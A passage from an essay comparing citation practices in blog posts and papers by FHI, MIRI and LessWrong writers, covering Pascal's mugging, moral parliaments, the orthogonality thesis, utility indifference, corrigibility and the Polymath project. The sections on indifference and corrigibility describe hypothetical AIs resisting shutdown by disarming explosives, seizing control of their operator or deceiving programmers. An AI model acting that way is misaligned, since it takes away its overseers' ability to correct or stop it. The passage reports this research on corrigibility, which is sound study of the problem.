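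You will think he is lying, but expected utility theory requires you to multiply the number of deaths by the probability that he is telling the truth. Yudkowsky took his probabilities from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a hypothesis becomes half as likely with each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. If the shortest program for the stranger's story has 1,000 digits, the story's probability is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, but dividing 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10³⁰¹ hardly changes it. If you still hesitate, he can add another arrow. That might lengthen the program by ten digits and make his story a thousand times less likely, but the threat grows by a far larger factor.

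Most people would laugh at the mugger and walk on. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that did the calculation might sacrifice everything on Earth for a tiny chance of saving so many lives. He considered assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that require a lot of computing, but that would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, and he left the puzzle unsolved.

The post names several technical ideas but no scholarly paper or book, and it mentions philosophers only in the names of familiar ideas, such as Pascal's Wager and Occam's razor. Yudkowsky thanks three associates with whom he had discussed a variant in 2006, and invites answers from "any analytic philosophers who might happen to read Overcoming Bias". Such philosophers could have told him about the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game whose expected prize is infinite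 although a large win is very unlikely. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, and Yudkowsky asks in the post whether he himself is doing something similar. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that such games pose a problem for anyone whose utility has no upper limit.

Yudkowsky addressed the many-gods reply to Pascal without attributing it to anyone. One commenter made the similar point that refusing to pay might save as many people as it killed. Another answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, and that with stakes this large a slight difference is enough.

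The post also led to new work. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" in a comment. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 others, so the probability that you are one of them should shrink as the number grows. Yudkowsky objected that this could rule out a claim to be in that position even given good evidence for it. In 2007, Peter de Blanc, one of the associates Yudkowsky had thanked, wrote a mathematical paper on the convergence of expected utilities.

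### Bostrom's three pages in *Analysis*

Bostrom (2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, for *Analysis*, a journal that specialises in short philosophy papers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return ten times its value the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, but Pascal now thinks he is much less likely to pay, because he probably doesn't have that much money.

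The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is:

10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 day = 99 days

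Pascal can find no mistake and hands over the wallet.

Bostrom made the assumptions clearer than Yudkowsky had. His Pascal counts 2,000 happy days as exactly 2,000 times as good as one, puts no upper limit on utility, and rejects both risk aversion and any discount for later happiness. A reader who dislikes the conclusion can decide which assumption to give up. Readers also need no computer science to follow the dialogue, which never mentions AI.

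But Bostrom left out Yudkowsky's best argument. Pascal was right to lower his estimate when the mugger offered 2,000 times the money, and he could have done the same when the mugger offered happy days instead. He loses because he agrees to use the same probability for every promise, however large. Yudkowsky argued that the probability can't fall fast enough to offset the growing promises, at least for anyone who uses Solomonoff's method, because huge numbers can have very short descriptions.

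The article has no reference list. In its single footnote, Bostrom says that various people had recently discussed related scenarios informally, credits Yudkowsky only with naming the problem, gives the address of Yudkowsky's blog post, and thanks Toby Ord and Rebecca Roache for comments. That post is the only work he cites, although he was a professional philosopher writing for a refereed journal. His Pascal mentions critiques of the Wager, but Bostrom doesn't identify them, and he doesn't mention the St Petersburg paradox. A three-page dialogue leaves little room for scholarship, but he could have added a second footnote.

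Publication made the puzzle easier for other philosophers to cite. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) cite Bostrom's article, but not Yudkowsky's post, alongside a related puzzle. They list three responses to such cases: abandoning expected utility, limiting utility, and giving outlandish claims a probability of zero. A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, takes its structure from Bostrom and credits Yudkowsky with the term, but places his 2007 post on LessWrong, which did not exist then. The post was moved there later.

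### A parliament of moral theories

Someone unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar problem. In the comments on his post about it, Bostrom gave the example of a strict Kantian theory that treats every lie as infinitely bad. If you think this theory has a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, and you weight each theory's values by its probability and add them up, it will outweigh every theory with finite values, even one you are almost certain is true.

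In the post *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) starts by pointing out that you can't simply apply expected utility theory to moral uncertainty, because on many moral theories you should not always maximise expected utility. Even theories that judge acts only by their results are hard to combine. Suppose an action adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2, because it creates someone less happy than the people who already exist. If you are unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, you don't know how to weigh the 5 against the 2, because they are on different scales.

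Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates bargain with one another and then vote, and you do what they decide. Suppose Maya is 60 per cent confident that only people matter and 40 per cent confident that all animals do. She has to decide whether to eat meat for the next year, and whether to give £1,000 to a charity that buys malaria nets or to a donkey sanctuary. The points below show how good each combination is according to each theory. Points in different columns can't be compared.

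| Maya's choice | Only people matter (60 delegates) | All animals matter (40 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| Meat and nets | 11 | 0 |
| Vegetables and nets | 10 | 10 |
| Meat and donkeys | 1 | 1 |
| Vegetables and donkeys | 0 | 11 |

Under ordinary majority rule, the 60 delegates would win both votes and get 11 points, so they would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom avoided this by having the delegates believe that a lottery will decide each issue, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, the first group can expect 60 per cent of 11 points, or 6.6, and the second can expect 4.4. If each side gives up the issue it cares less about and they agree on vegetables and nets, both get 10. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so Maya never has to act on an unlucky draw.

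The parliament also prevents a theory from gaining influence by assigning higher stakes. Suppose the second theory's points were all 1,000 times higher, because there are so many animals. If Maya put both columns on one scale and maximised the expected total, she would have to give the money to the donkeys too, since that choice would score 4,400 and the compromise only 4,006. In the parliament, the theory would still have 40 delegates, and they would accept the same deal.

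The model works less well when the delegates have nothing to trade. If Maya's only decision is about meat, the 60 delegates outvote the 40, even though the decision matters little under the first theory and a great deal under the second.

### What Bostrom's post left out

Bostrom doesn't mention any earlier work on moral uncertainty in his post. The only person he names is Ord, his co-author on the planned paper. He writes that they had arguments against "a few possible 'solutions'", but doesn't say whose they were.

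The modern literature on moral uncertainty was small even in 2020, when MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty*, counted only one book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length. Catholic theologians, starting with Bartolomé de Medina in 1577, had discussed the similar question of whether you may follow a respectable moral opinion when the opposite one seems more likely to be true. Pascal attacked the permissive answer in 1657, so he is a precedent for the moral parliament as well as for Pascal's mugging.

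Some of the omissions concern points that Bostrom makes himself. He warns against letting "one's current favorite moral theory" dictate everything. In a paper on that approach, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson traces it to a 1996 article by Edward Gracely, and the name "My Favourite Theory" to a 2000 book by Ted Lockhart. Gracely's article was about whether the judgements of different ethical theories can be compared, which is the problem Bostrom raises with total and average happiness. Lockhart also proposed rescaling theories so that each has the same distance between its best and worst options. This is probably the nearest precedent for the parliament, because it too prevents a theory from winning because its numbers are bigger.

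Bostrom or Ord probably knew some of this. In an undated abstract for a seminar at the Oxford Martin School, Ord wrote that very little work existed on moral uncertainty and that the most common approach, following the theory you find most plausible, was demonstrably unacceptable. Bostrom's training shows in how well he chose the difficulties, but not in his references. Yudkowsky's post similarly answers the standard reply to Pascal without citing a source.

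In these two posts, the philosopher Bostrom cited no more than the self-taught Yudkowsky. That counts against the common-cause explanation, which predicts fewer gaps in posts by FHI's philosophers, and suggests that the institutes differed partly in what happened after posting. But two posts are a very small sample, and they had different purposes. Bostrom expected to write a paper and could leave the references for that, while Yudkowsky was asking for help with a problem he couldn't solve.

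### Twelve years without the paper

According to Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Bostrom first suggested the parliament in 2006, fifteen years before their report. One likely reason for the gap is that the idea was hard to work out in full. Bostrom called it a metaphor in the post, and in a comment he admitted that it was "far from a complete formal model". He had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which tactics, such as blackmail, the delegates could use. Newberry and Ord concede that a complete specification might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

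Both men also had other work. Bostrom began the book that led to *Superintelligence* in 2009. Ord continued to study moral uncertainty, but much of his work appeared under other people's names or in joint publications. MacAskill and colleagues explain that many passages in MacAskill's doctoral thesis cited unpublished work by Ord, and the thesis became the basis for most of their book. By default, the book recommends maximising "expected choiceworthiness", which means multiplying how strongly each theory favours an option by your confidence in the theory and adding up the results. Ord had therefore helped develop the parliament's main rival. The common-cause explanation relies on the pressure at FHI to produce academic papers, but that pressure was evidently not enough to get the parliament paper written.

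Meanwhile, people kept using the blog post. Muehlhauser and Williamson borrowed its parliament for their 2013 defence of CEV. Around 2014, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* invited LessWrong's readers to turn the parliament into a formal theory together. One reader suggested the Nash bargaining solution from economics, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Another proposed raising the gains to different powers to give some theories more bargaining power. The project produced useful suggestions but no finished model. In September 2019, someone was still asking on the Effective Altruism Forum whether any thorough discussion of moral parliaments existed.

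Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had just completed one kind of answer. Their draft of August 2019 uses the Nash solution with exponents equal to the person's confidence in each theory. With two theories, it chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is an option's value according to a theory, d is its value if bargaining fails, and p is the person's confidence in the theory. If failure means zero points for each side, Maya's compromise scores 10, meat with donkeys scores 1, and the other two combinations score nothing.

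They tentatively rejected the method in favour of a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. One reason was that the method's answer depends on whether you take decisions together or separately. If Maya considers meat alone, she should choose it with 60 per cent probability, but if she considers both decisions together, she should give it up. Another reason was that the method can rate splitting a donation between two causes as equal to tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum, although people who want to split their money rarely want to gamble with it.

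The draft lists about eighty works, including Lockhart's book and Bostrom's article on Pascal's mugging, but not Bostrom's post on the parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored bargaining theory for this purpose. They credit Cotton-Barratt with the idea of using the Nash solution and don't mention the forum discussion. One participant in that discussion had written a preprint with Ord and MacAskill, a description that fits Cotton-Barratt, so he may well have known about it. A few comments contain much less than a 31-page paper, and he could have had the idea independently, but academics can evidently overlook forum posts, as bloggers can overlook journal articles. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) also names only Greaves and Cotton-Barratt as having discussed a bargaining approach.

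The journal version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) adds the missing credit to Bostrom. Its abstract opens by crediting "Nick Bostrom and others" with the parliamentary analogy. A referee may have asked for this, or Greaves and Cotton-Barratt may have added it themselves.

### The report of 2021

Newberry and Ord's report has 20 references in 16 pages. Five are works on moral uncertainty from before the 2009 post: Medina, Pascal, Gracely, a 1977 article by Lockhart and a 2006 article by Jacob Ross. The report doesn't cite Lockhart's book. FHI published the report on the parliament itself, without journal review, but it engages with far more philosophy than the refereed article on Pascal's mugging.

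Newberry and Ord also explain the rival views and test them on an example in which Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She divides her confidence among four moral theories. The one she finds most plausible, at 40 per cent, favours the pie. The linguine has the best chance of being permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it, even though it has only a 30 per cent chance of being permissible.

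Newberry and Ord acknowledge the model's weaknesses. With three equally likely theories, for example, two can prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A, so the parliament's choices go round in a circle. A participant in the 2014 discussion had described the same problem. Newberry and Ord list their closest competitor, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft, in their references but never discuss it in the text, and they write that nobody had set the parliament down "in a formal context until now".

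Newberry and Ord also don't mention an objection from the comments on Bostrom's original post. Suppose 30 delegates want an option that everyone else considers disastrous. The other 70 belong to seven theories with ten delegates each, and each theory slightly prefers a different acceptable option. They believe that a lottery will decide, so they see no point in uniting behind one option, which would leave the disaster's chance at 30 per cent. But the parliament secretly adopts whichever option has the most votes, so the disastrous option wins by 30 votes to 10. The objection applies to Newberry and Ord's proposal because they recommend the same pretend lottery and the same secret rule as Bostrom.

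## Stuart Armstrong's forum drafts, technical reports and journal papers

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician FHI hired in 2011 to work on AI safety, posted on LessWrong and also published FHI reports, conference papers and journal articles, so his work, like Yudkowsky's, can be compared across formats. He presented two ideas in several of them: that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that programmers could make a machine indifferent to being switched off.

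### Hume in three texts

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, one an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could be far cleverer than any person and care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares this with the Humean theory of motivation. David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without being motivated to act on it.

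Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three ways his own thesis could hold without it. A machine might have desires strong enough to override any belief that motivates by itself. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. Bostrom also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Parfit considers this man irrational, but Bostrom replies that he could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all that "intelligence" means in the thesis.

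Bostrom cites three modern defences of the Humean theory, by Michael Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu, but not its well-known critics, such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell. He does name a precedent, explain how his terms differ from other philosophers' and answer an objection. The article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal on the philosophy of AI, and he thanks three anonymous referees.

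Armstrong (2012), in *General purpose intelligence*, defended a slightly narrower version of the thesis. He posted the text on LessWrong as a draft academic paper, aimed mainly at philosophers, and asked for comments. Most of its arguments are his own. In one, he imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. Its owner could connect it to an ordinary AI with any goal, which would ask the oracle about the results of each possible action and pick the one that best served that goal. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who denies the thesis must also hold that nobody can build an oracle.

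In the draft, Armstrong calls the thesis analogous to Hume's view and cites the whole of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, without a page number. He names none of the later philosophers who wrote about motivation, and he also omits them from his 2013 article in *Analysis and Metaphysics*.

| | Bostrom's article (2012) | Armstrong's draft (2012) | Armstrong's article (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the reference list | 22 | 12 | 15 |
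| Of these, by FHI or Singularity Institute writers | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Hume | Named, but no work listed | *Treatise* listed | *Treatise* listed |
| Later work on the Humean theory | Smith, Lewis, Sinhababu | None | None |
| Moral realism | Argues that the thesis could survive it | Leaves it out on purpose | Says openly that it will not discuss the literature |

The fall from five to three in the second row is partly cosmetic, because Armstrong moved a work by Yudkowsky into a footnote and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book in the text. He also had less need than Bostrom to cite Smith or Lewis, because he told readers that Bostrom had already argued that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory, and they could follow that reference to find the modern works.

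### What the forum's readers contributed

LessWrong readers improved the draft considerably. Armstrong had claimed that AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal learner, would be the best possible agent for any goal expressible as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. One reader objected that AIXI can maximise only a reward signal received through its senses, and mentioned that Daniel Dewey had shown how hard this is to fix. Armstrong accepted the correction and said that "Daniel", evidently his FHI colleague Dewey, had not raised the problem when he reviewed the paper. The published article limits the claim to agents that maximise a reward signal.

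Several other changes match the comments closely. One reader asked what "small" meant in the claim that all superintelligences would share "a small set of goals", and the article defines the word. Another criticised a section on probability, which Armstrong removed. The same reader warned that AI researchers would think the paper attacked a position they didn't hold, because they expected their own methods to produce a benevolent machine. Armstrong promised a disclaimer, and the article has a new section that limits the lesson for designers to a warning that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals.

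Readers also urged him to make a weaker claim. He resisted at first, but in the article he added a second thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He also kept the original thesis, and a later forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that he doesn't make clear which one he is defending.

Armstrong credits the forum unevenly in the article. Paul Crowley, a LessWrong contributor, wrote the article's best line, a question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Crowley had said in the comments that he was happy for Armstrong to name him. Armstrong thanks him at the end but attributes the line to "an online commentator". In the footnotes, though, Armstrong links to one of his own forum posts and to a blog that criticised the thesis, which few philosophers writing for journals would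 have done at the time.

### Leaving out moral realism

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Some also believe that any fully rational being would recognise these facts and act on them, so their work is the obvious place to look for objections to the orthogonality thesis. A reader suggested that Armstrong explain why philosophers might expect intelligent agents to converge on one morality. Armstrong answered that he was "deliberately avoiding that route" because philosophers would get defensive if he mentioned moral realism at all. The reader asked whether they wouldn't notice anyway.

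Armstrong knew this literature. When another reader challenged him to referee his own paper as a moral realist, he said that he had read "the various papers" and had tried and failed to adopt their position. He found the arguments weak, and every work a philosopher recommended had made moral realism seem less likely to him. Authors rarely explain an omission this frankly, and a journal article would probably have left the explanation out.

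However, Armstrong's knowledge of the field had limits. A commenter suggested that people believe in physical objects because acting on that belief works well, and that moral realists could defend moral facts in the same way. Armstrong found this interesting and asked whether the argument was new. The commenter would have been "astonished" if it were, but could not name a source. In 1988, the philosopher Richard Boyd had published a well-known defence of moral realism that relied on a comparison with science. A referee who worked on moral realism would probably have known where to look.

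In the article, Armstrong says that his thesis is related to moral realism but that he will not address the "fertile and extensive literature" on it. His first reason is that philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and no experiment can settle their dispute, while his own question, which goals programmers could give a machine, is mainly empirical. His second is that he hopes starting from computing will shed new light on the old debate. Armstrong still doesn't answer the realists, but readers of the article now know that the literature exists.

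Armstrong also names an opponent, Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that acting requires, and must therefore grant everyone else a right to them. If he is right, a rational machine would have to respect people's rights. Armstrong presents this as a reason the thesis needs defending, but doesn't identify a mistake in Gewirth's reasoning.

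Armstrong probably learned of Gewirth's relevance from an event at his own institute, so this reference need not have come from a referee or a commenter. He cites Gewirth as the basis of a paper by András Kornai, which he lists as a contribution to the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford. FHI hosted that conference in December 2012, according to Sandberg, about half a year after the draft. The delay between draft and article gave Armstrong time to add the reference, much as the slow production of *Global Catastrophic Risks* had let Yudkowsky add two late references.

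The article also improves on Bostrom's in one place. Agents with very different final goals would all find more power useful, and Armstrong points out that power in this sense resembles what Rawls called "primary goods", which people have reason to want whatever else they want. Bostrom discusses such goods at length and credits the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with pioneering work on them, but doesn't cite Rawls.

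It is hard to tell how much any referee influenced these changes. *Analysis and Metaphysics* is much less prominent than *Minds and Machines* and, despite its name, has no connection with *Analysis*, where Bostrom published his dialogue on Pascal's mugging. The journal's publisher, Addleton Academic Publishers, sells *General Purpose Intelligence* on its website. Armstrong thanks 20 people by name and two more by their forum names, but no anonymous referees. The copy on FHI's website misspells Gewirth's name in the text, mentions an "indifference" thesis without defining it, and keeps the forum draft's repeated phrase "an entity an entity". It shows no sign of a demanding review, though it may predate the journal's editing.

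Armstrong wrote the paper partly to have something to show people who assume that a smart AI will be nice, and partly to force moral realists to give specific arguments. He ended his list of reasons with "And I want a publication", which makes sense at an institute whose researchers needed work that other academics would recognise.

### Utility indifference: a report with three references

In *Utility indifference*, a five-page FHI technical report, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI surrounded by explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if it misbehaves. The AI can't achieve its goals once it is destroyed, so it has a reason to disarm the explosives or take control of the person. Armstrong's solution is to change what the AI wants. Suppose it expects 100 units of utility if the explosives fail and none if they go off. The programmers add 100 units to every outcome in which the explosives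 go off. The AI then expects 100 units either way and gains nothing by interfering.

In general, if u is the AI's original utility function, the new one gives each world in which the explosives go off the value

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where U(E₁) is the average utility the AI expects if they go off and U(E₀) is the average if they don't. The two averages must cover worlds with the same history up to that moment.

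The same method can make an AI accept new goals. In a later forum note, *Indifference utility functions*, Armstrong adds a "compensatory reward" for the change. If the AI expects 100 units from keeping its old goal and 60 from pursuing a new one, it receives 40 extra units for switching. He wrote the note after presenting only a simpler version at a workshop at FHI that MIRI's researchers attended.

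The 2010 report lists three works: Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems, Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and a forthcoming paper by Armstrong and three FHI colleagues. All three come from the small circle of people writing about dangerous AI. They support the claim that the problem exists, but none is a precedent for the solution. The closest precedent may be in the economics of insurance. If a policy pays exactly what a house is worth, the owner has no financial reason to prevent a fire, and if it pays more, the owner has a reason to start one. Economists had written about such incentives for decades, but the report doesn't mention their work.

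Armstrong also posted the idea on LessWrong in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, and readers tested it in the comments. One suggested making the AI certain that the explosives would fail, which has much the same effect. Armstrong replied that an AI might behave badly after seeing something it had considered impossible. Another reader claimed that an indifferent agent could cheat by buying a lottery ticket and arranging for someone to kill it if it lost. It would survive mostly in worlds where it had won, so the formula would seem to give its death the value of a win. Armstrong sent the reader to the FHI report and explained that the formula compares only worlds with the same history. By the time the agent dies, it has already lost the lottery in both worlds, so it gains nothing. The reader agreed and apologised for not having read part of the report carefully.

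The report was useful in that discussion because it stated the conditions precisely, but it did not become well known on the forum. A later post, *Utility indifference (2010) by FHI researcher*, says that LessWrong had not yet linked to it, apparently overlooking the link in Armstrong's comment.

### The corrigibility paper

Armstrong then joined three MIRI researchers, Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, to write *Corrigibility* (2015), which addresses a broader problem. They call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They study the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button and otherwise carry on with its normal task. It should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor try to make them press it, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

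The reward for shutting down is hard to choose. Suppose the agent expects 100 units from carrying on. If shutting down is worth only 20, the agent has a reason to deceive its programmers so that they leave the shutdown button alone, but if shutting down is worth 200, it has a reason to behave dangerously so that they press it. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Setting the two values equal removes both incentives in this simple case, and they credit Armstrong with a technique for keeping them equal. They admit that no proposal yet meets all their conditions.

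The paper's opening sections cite the three writers in the 2010 report's list (Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom) and two works from outside the circle. One is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, the foundation of expected utility theory. The MIRI authors had written on decision theory, so they had good reason to start from that theory. The other is a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The example shows how a machine can satisfy its instructions in a way that nobody intended.

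The paper is less careful about attributing rival solutions. Soares and colleagues reject the "simple" proposal of making an agent uncertain about its own goals, but don't attribute it to anyone in that passage. Dewey had published a design of that kind in 2011, and had since become Armstrong's colleague. The paper's objection is substantial. An agent told to find out what satisfies people might study which drugs do so best, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

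MIRI announced that a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI-2015, a large AI conference, had accepted the paper. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference, but the paper has become the standard starting point for its subject. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) judges later work by the earlier paper's conditions and finds that researchers have made little progress since.

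The same year, Armstrong alone wrote *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), also an AAAI workshop paper, about machines that learn their values from people and might manipulate what they learn. He adapts indifference to this problem and cites his own 2010 FHI report as the source of the idea.

### A co-author from machine learning

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong move the problem into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind. MIRI described Armstrong as a research associate, and the paper lists both MIRI and FHI as his affiliations.

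Suppose a robot can earn 6 points by working indoors, or go through a door and earn 10 outside. Half the time, an operator turns it back at the door and it earns nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning method, values going through the door by what the robot actually does next. That averages 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, and the interruptions have changed its behaviour. Q-learning, also standard, uses the best action available outside, whether or not the robot gets to take it. It values the door at 10 points, so the robot keeps going out however often the operator stops it. Computer scientists call this kind of method "off-policy".

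Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility formally and prove that Q-learning already has it, while Sarsa needs only a small change. Their abstract doesn't use the words "utility indifference" or "corrigible", but the work is clearly related to both ideas. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, summarises their method as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. Armstrong used an extra 100 units for the same purpose in 2010.

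The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which reviews submissions. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had an interest in saying so, called the conference one of the most prestigious in machine learning. The conference is well established, and it was the most selective venue for any of Armstrong's papers on the subject. He and his co-author also translated the idea into another field's terms better here than he did in his other papers, so a machine-learning researcher who had never heard of MIRI could tell from the abstract which algorithms the result covered.

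### Format, co-author or subject

Format made a noticeable but limited difference to Armstrong's work on orthogonality. Between the draft and the article, he added six works to the reference list and became more open about what he had left out. He added nothing on the modern theory of motivation, the philosophical work closest to his thesis. Bostrom did better on the same subject in the same year. His training in philosophy may explain that, although he had cited no philosophers in his article on Pascal's mugging.

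Co-authors seem to have mattered more in the work on indifference. Writing alone in 2010, Armstrong cited only people who worked on the dangers of AI. With MIRI's decision theorists he started from expected utility theory, and with Orseau in 2016 he used the concepts of reinforcement learning. But the 2016 paper also had a different venue and a more technical subject, so Orseau's influence is hard to isolate. The Future of Humanity Institute lists a 2015 paper on off-policy learning by Armstrong alone, so he was working with the reinforcement learning literature at least a year before the joint paper came out, though he may already have been talking to Orseau.

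The subject probably had the largest effect on how Armstrong and Yudkowsky treated other people's work. When readers told Armstrong that he had misdescribed AIXI, he thanked them and changed the claim. Philosophers recommended books on moral realism to him, but the ones he read left him less convinced of it. Similarly, Yudkowsky often cited psychologists but hardly ever cited moral philosophers. Both men were open to correction from the technical literature and expected much less from moral philosophy.

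A philosopher as co-author might have changed Armstrong's orthogonality article, as Levinstein seems to have changed Soares's work on decision theory. Advice from Bostrom and Ord, whom Armstrong thanks for their help with the draft, did not change it, even though Bostrom had just cited Smith, Lewis and Sinhababu in his own article on the same thesis.

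## Blog-first research outside the two institutes

Blogging alone does not seem to make authors neglect earlier work. In 2009, a group of mathematicians proved a theorem in the comments of a blog and credited their predecessors thoroughly. But from 2020, researchers studying the insides of neural networks published mainly on blogs and forums, and specialists in natural language processing accused them of rediscovering known methods.

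### A theorem proved in blog comments

When Muehlhauser wanted the Singularity Institute to publish mostly online in 2011, his model was the Polymath project. *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, Barany (2010) traces the project to a speech that the physicist Michael Nielsen put on his website on 26 January 2009. Nielsen predicted that the internet would allow far larger scientific collaborations. The next day Tim Gowers offered to test this on his own blog. According to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*, Gowers wanted a problem that doesn't naturally split into many small tasks.

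He chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which is about a version of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. On the ordinary board, you can fill at most six of the nine squares without completing a row, a column or one particular diagonal (the other diagonal doesn't count). In six dimensions, the limit is 450 of 729 cells. The share you can fill drops from 67 to 62 per cent between these two cases, and according to the theorem it falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

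Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved this in 1991, using advanced methods from another branch of mathematics. Gowers was looking for an elementary proof of the first difficult case, or a reason to think that nobody would find one.

Before the discussion began, he posted a list of background topics and fifteen rules. He asked people not to go away and calculate on paper, because he wanted everyone to show their thinking as it happened. According to MAA (2009), the website of the Mathematical Association of America, the first to reply included the mathematician Jozsef Solymosi and Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher from Arizona. Nielsen hosted a wiki where participants collected background material.

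Participants often tried to relate their ideas to the existing literature, which Barany describes as a habit from ordinary mathematical research. He doesn't say how often they did this or how many precedents they missed. The project's papers are easier to check.

### What the Polymath papers credit

The group published under the name D. H. J. Polymath. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009) models its proof on an argument by Miklós Ajtai and Endre Szemerédi from the 1970s, and devotes a section to explaining that argument before adapting it.

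Ajtai and Szemerédi proved that if a fixed percentage of the points in a large enough square grid are marked, some marked point has two other marked points at equal distances from it, one to the right and one above. If there were no such "corner", some diagonal line would still contain many marked points, and any marked point in a certain large region next to it would complete a corner with two of them. That region must therefore contain no marked points, so they are more crowded elsewhere. You can then find a smaller grid with a higher percentage of marked points and repeat the argument. The percentage can't rise above 100, so there must be a corner.

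The Polymath collaborators wrote what they called a dictionary for translating each step from grids to their own problem. One step seemed impossible to translate, because Ajtai and Szemerédi had used a deep theorem of Szemerédi's and only a much weaker result was available in the new setting. The collaborators realised that a stronger version of that weak result was enough. They had to understand the earlier proof in detail to see which parts they could replace, so it shaped their own proof.

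The preprint lists 28 works, going back to the 1920s. The list omits Ajtai and Szemerédi's article, the paper's nearest precedent, although the text discusses it at length. A reader who checked only the list would conclude that the paper had missed the article.

The companion paper, *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers* (Polymath, 2010), does list the article among its 29 references. Several of the others are to work from the early 1970s on a related puzzle that Leo Moser posed in 1970. Earlier authors had solved the puzzle for up to four dimensions, and Polymath solved it for five and six. The list also has web pages, including a puzzle site and the project's own wiki.

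Formal papers also credited work done on the blog. On 9 March 2009, about five weeks after the first comments, the mathematician Tim Austin posted a different proof of the theorem. In *Deducing the Density Hales-Jewett Theorem from an infinitary removal lemma*, Austin (2009) acknowledged an observation from the group's unfinished work, and Polymath's first paper cites him. By contrast, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft on moral uncertainty left out both Bostrom's blog post and a forum discussion of a similar method.

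Referees probably had little influence on either reference list, since both come from preprints. Nielsen explains in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"* that the second paper was to appear in a birthday volume for Szemerédi. The volume's editor, Solymosi, already knew the project, having been one of the first people to comment on Gowers's post.

Polymath is good evidence that people can work quickly in blog comments and still connect their ideas to earlier results. It is weaker evidence that format has no effect, because participants knew from Gowers's first post that a paper might follow. They also had advantages that LessWrong's writers often lacked. Their problem had a standard name, so anyone could look it up, whereas Slepnev searched for "quining cooperation" and missed the work on program equilibrium. Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields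 Medalists, took part constantly. A schoolteacher could contribute without knowing the literature because others in the thread knew it.

### Two communities studying language models

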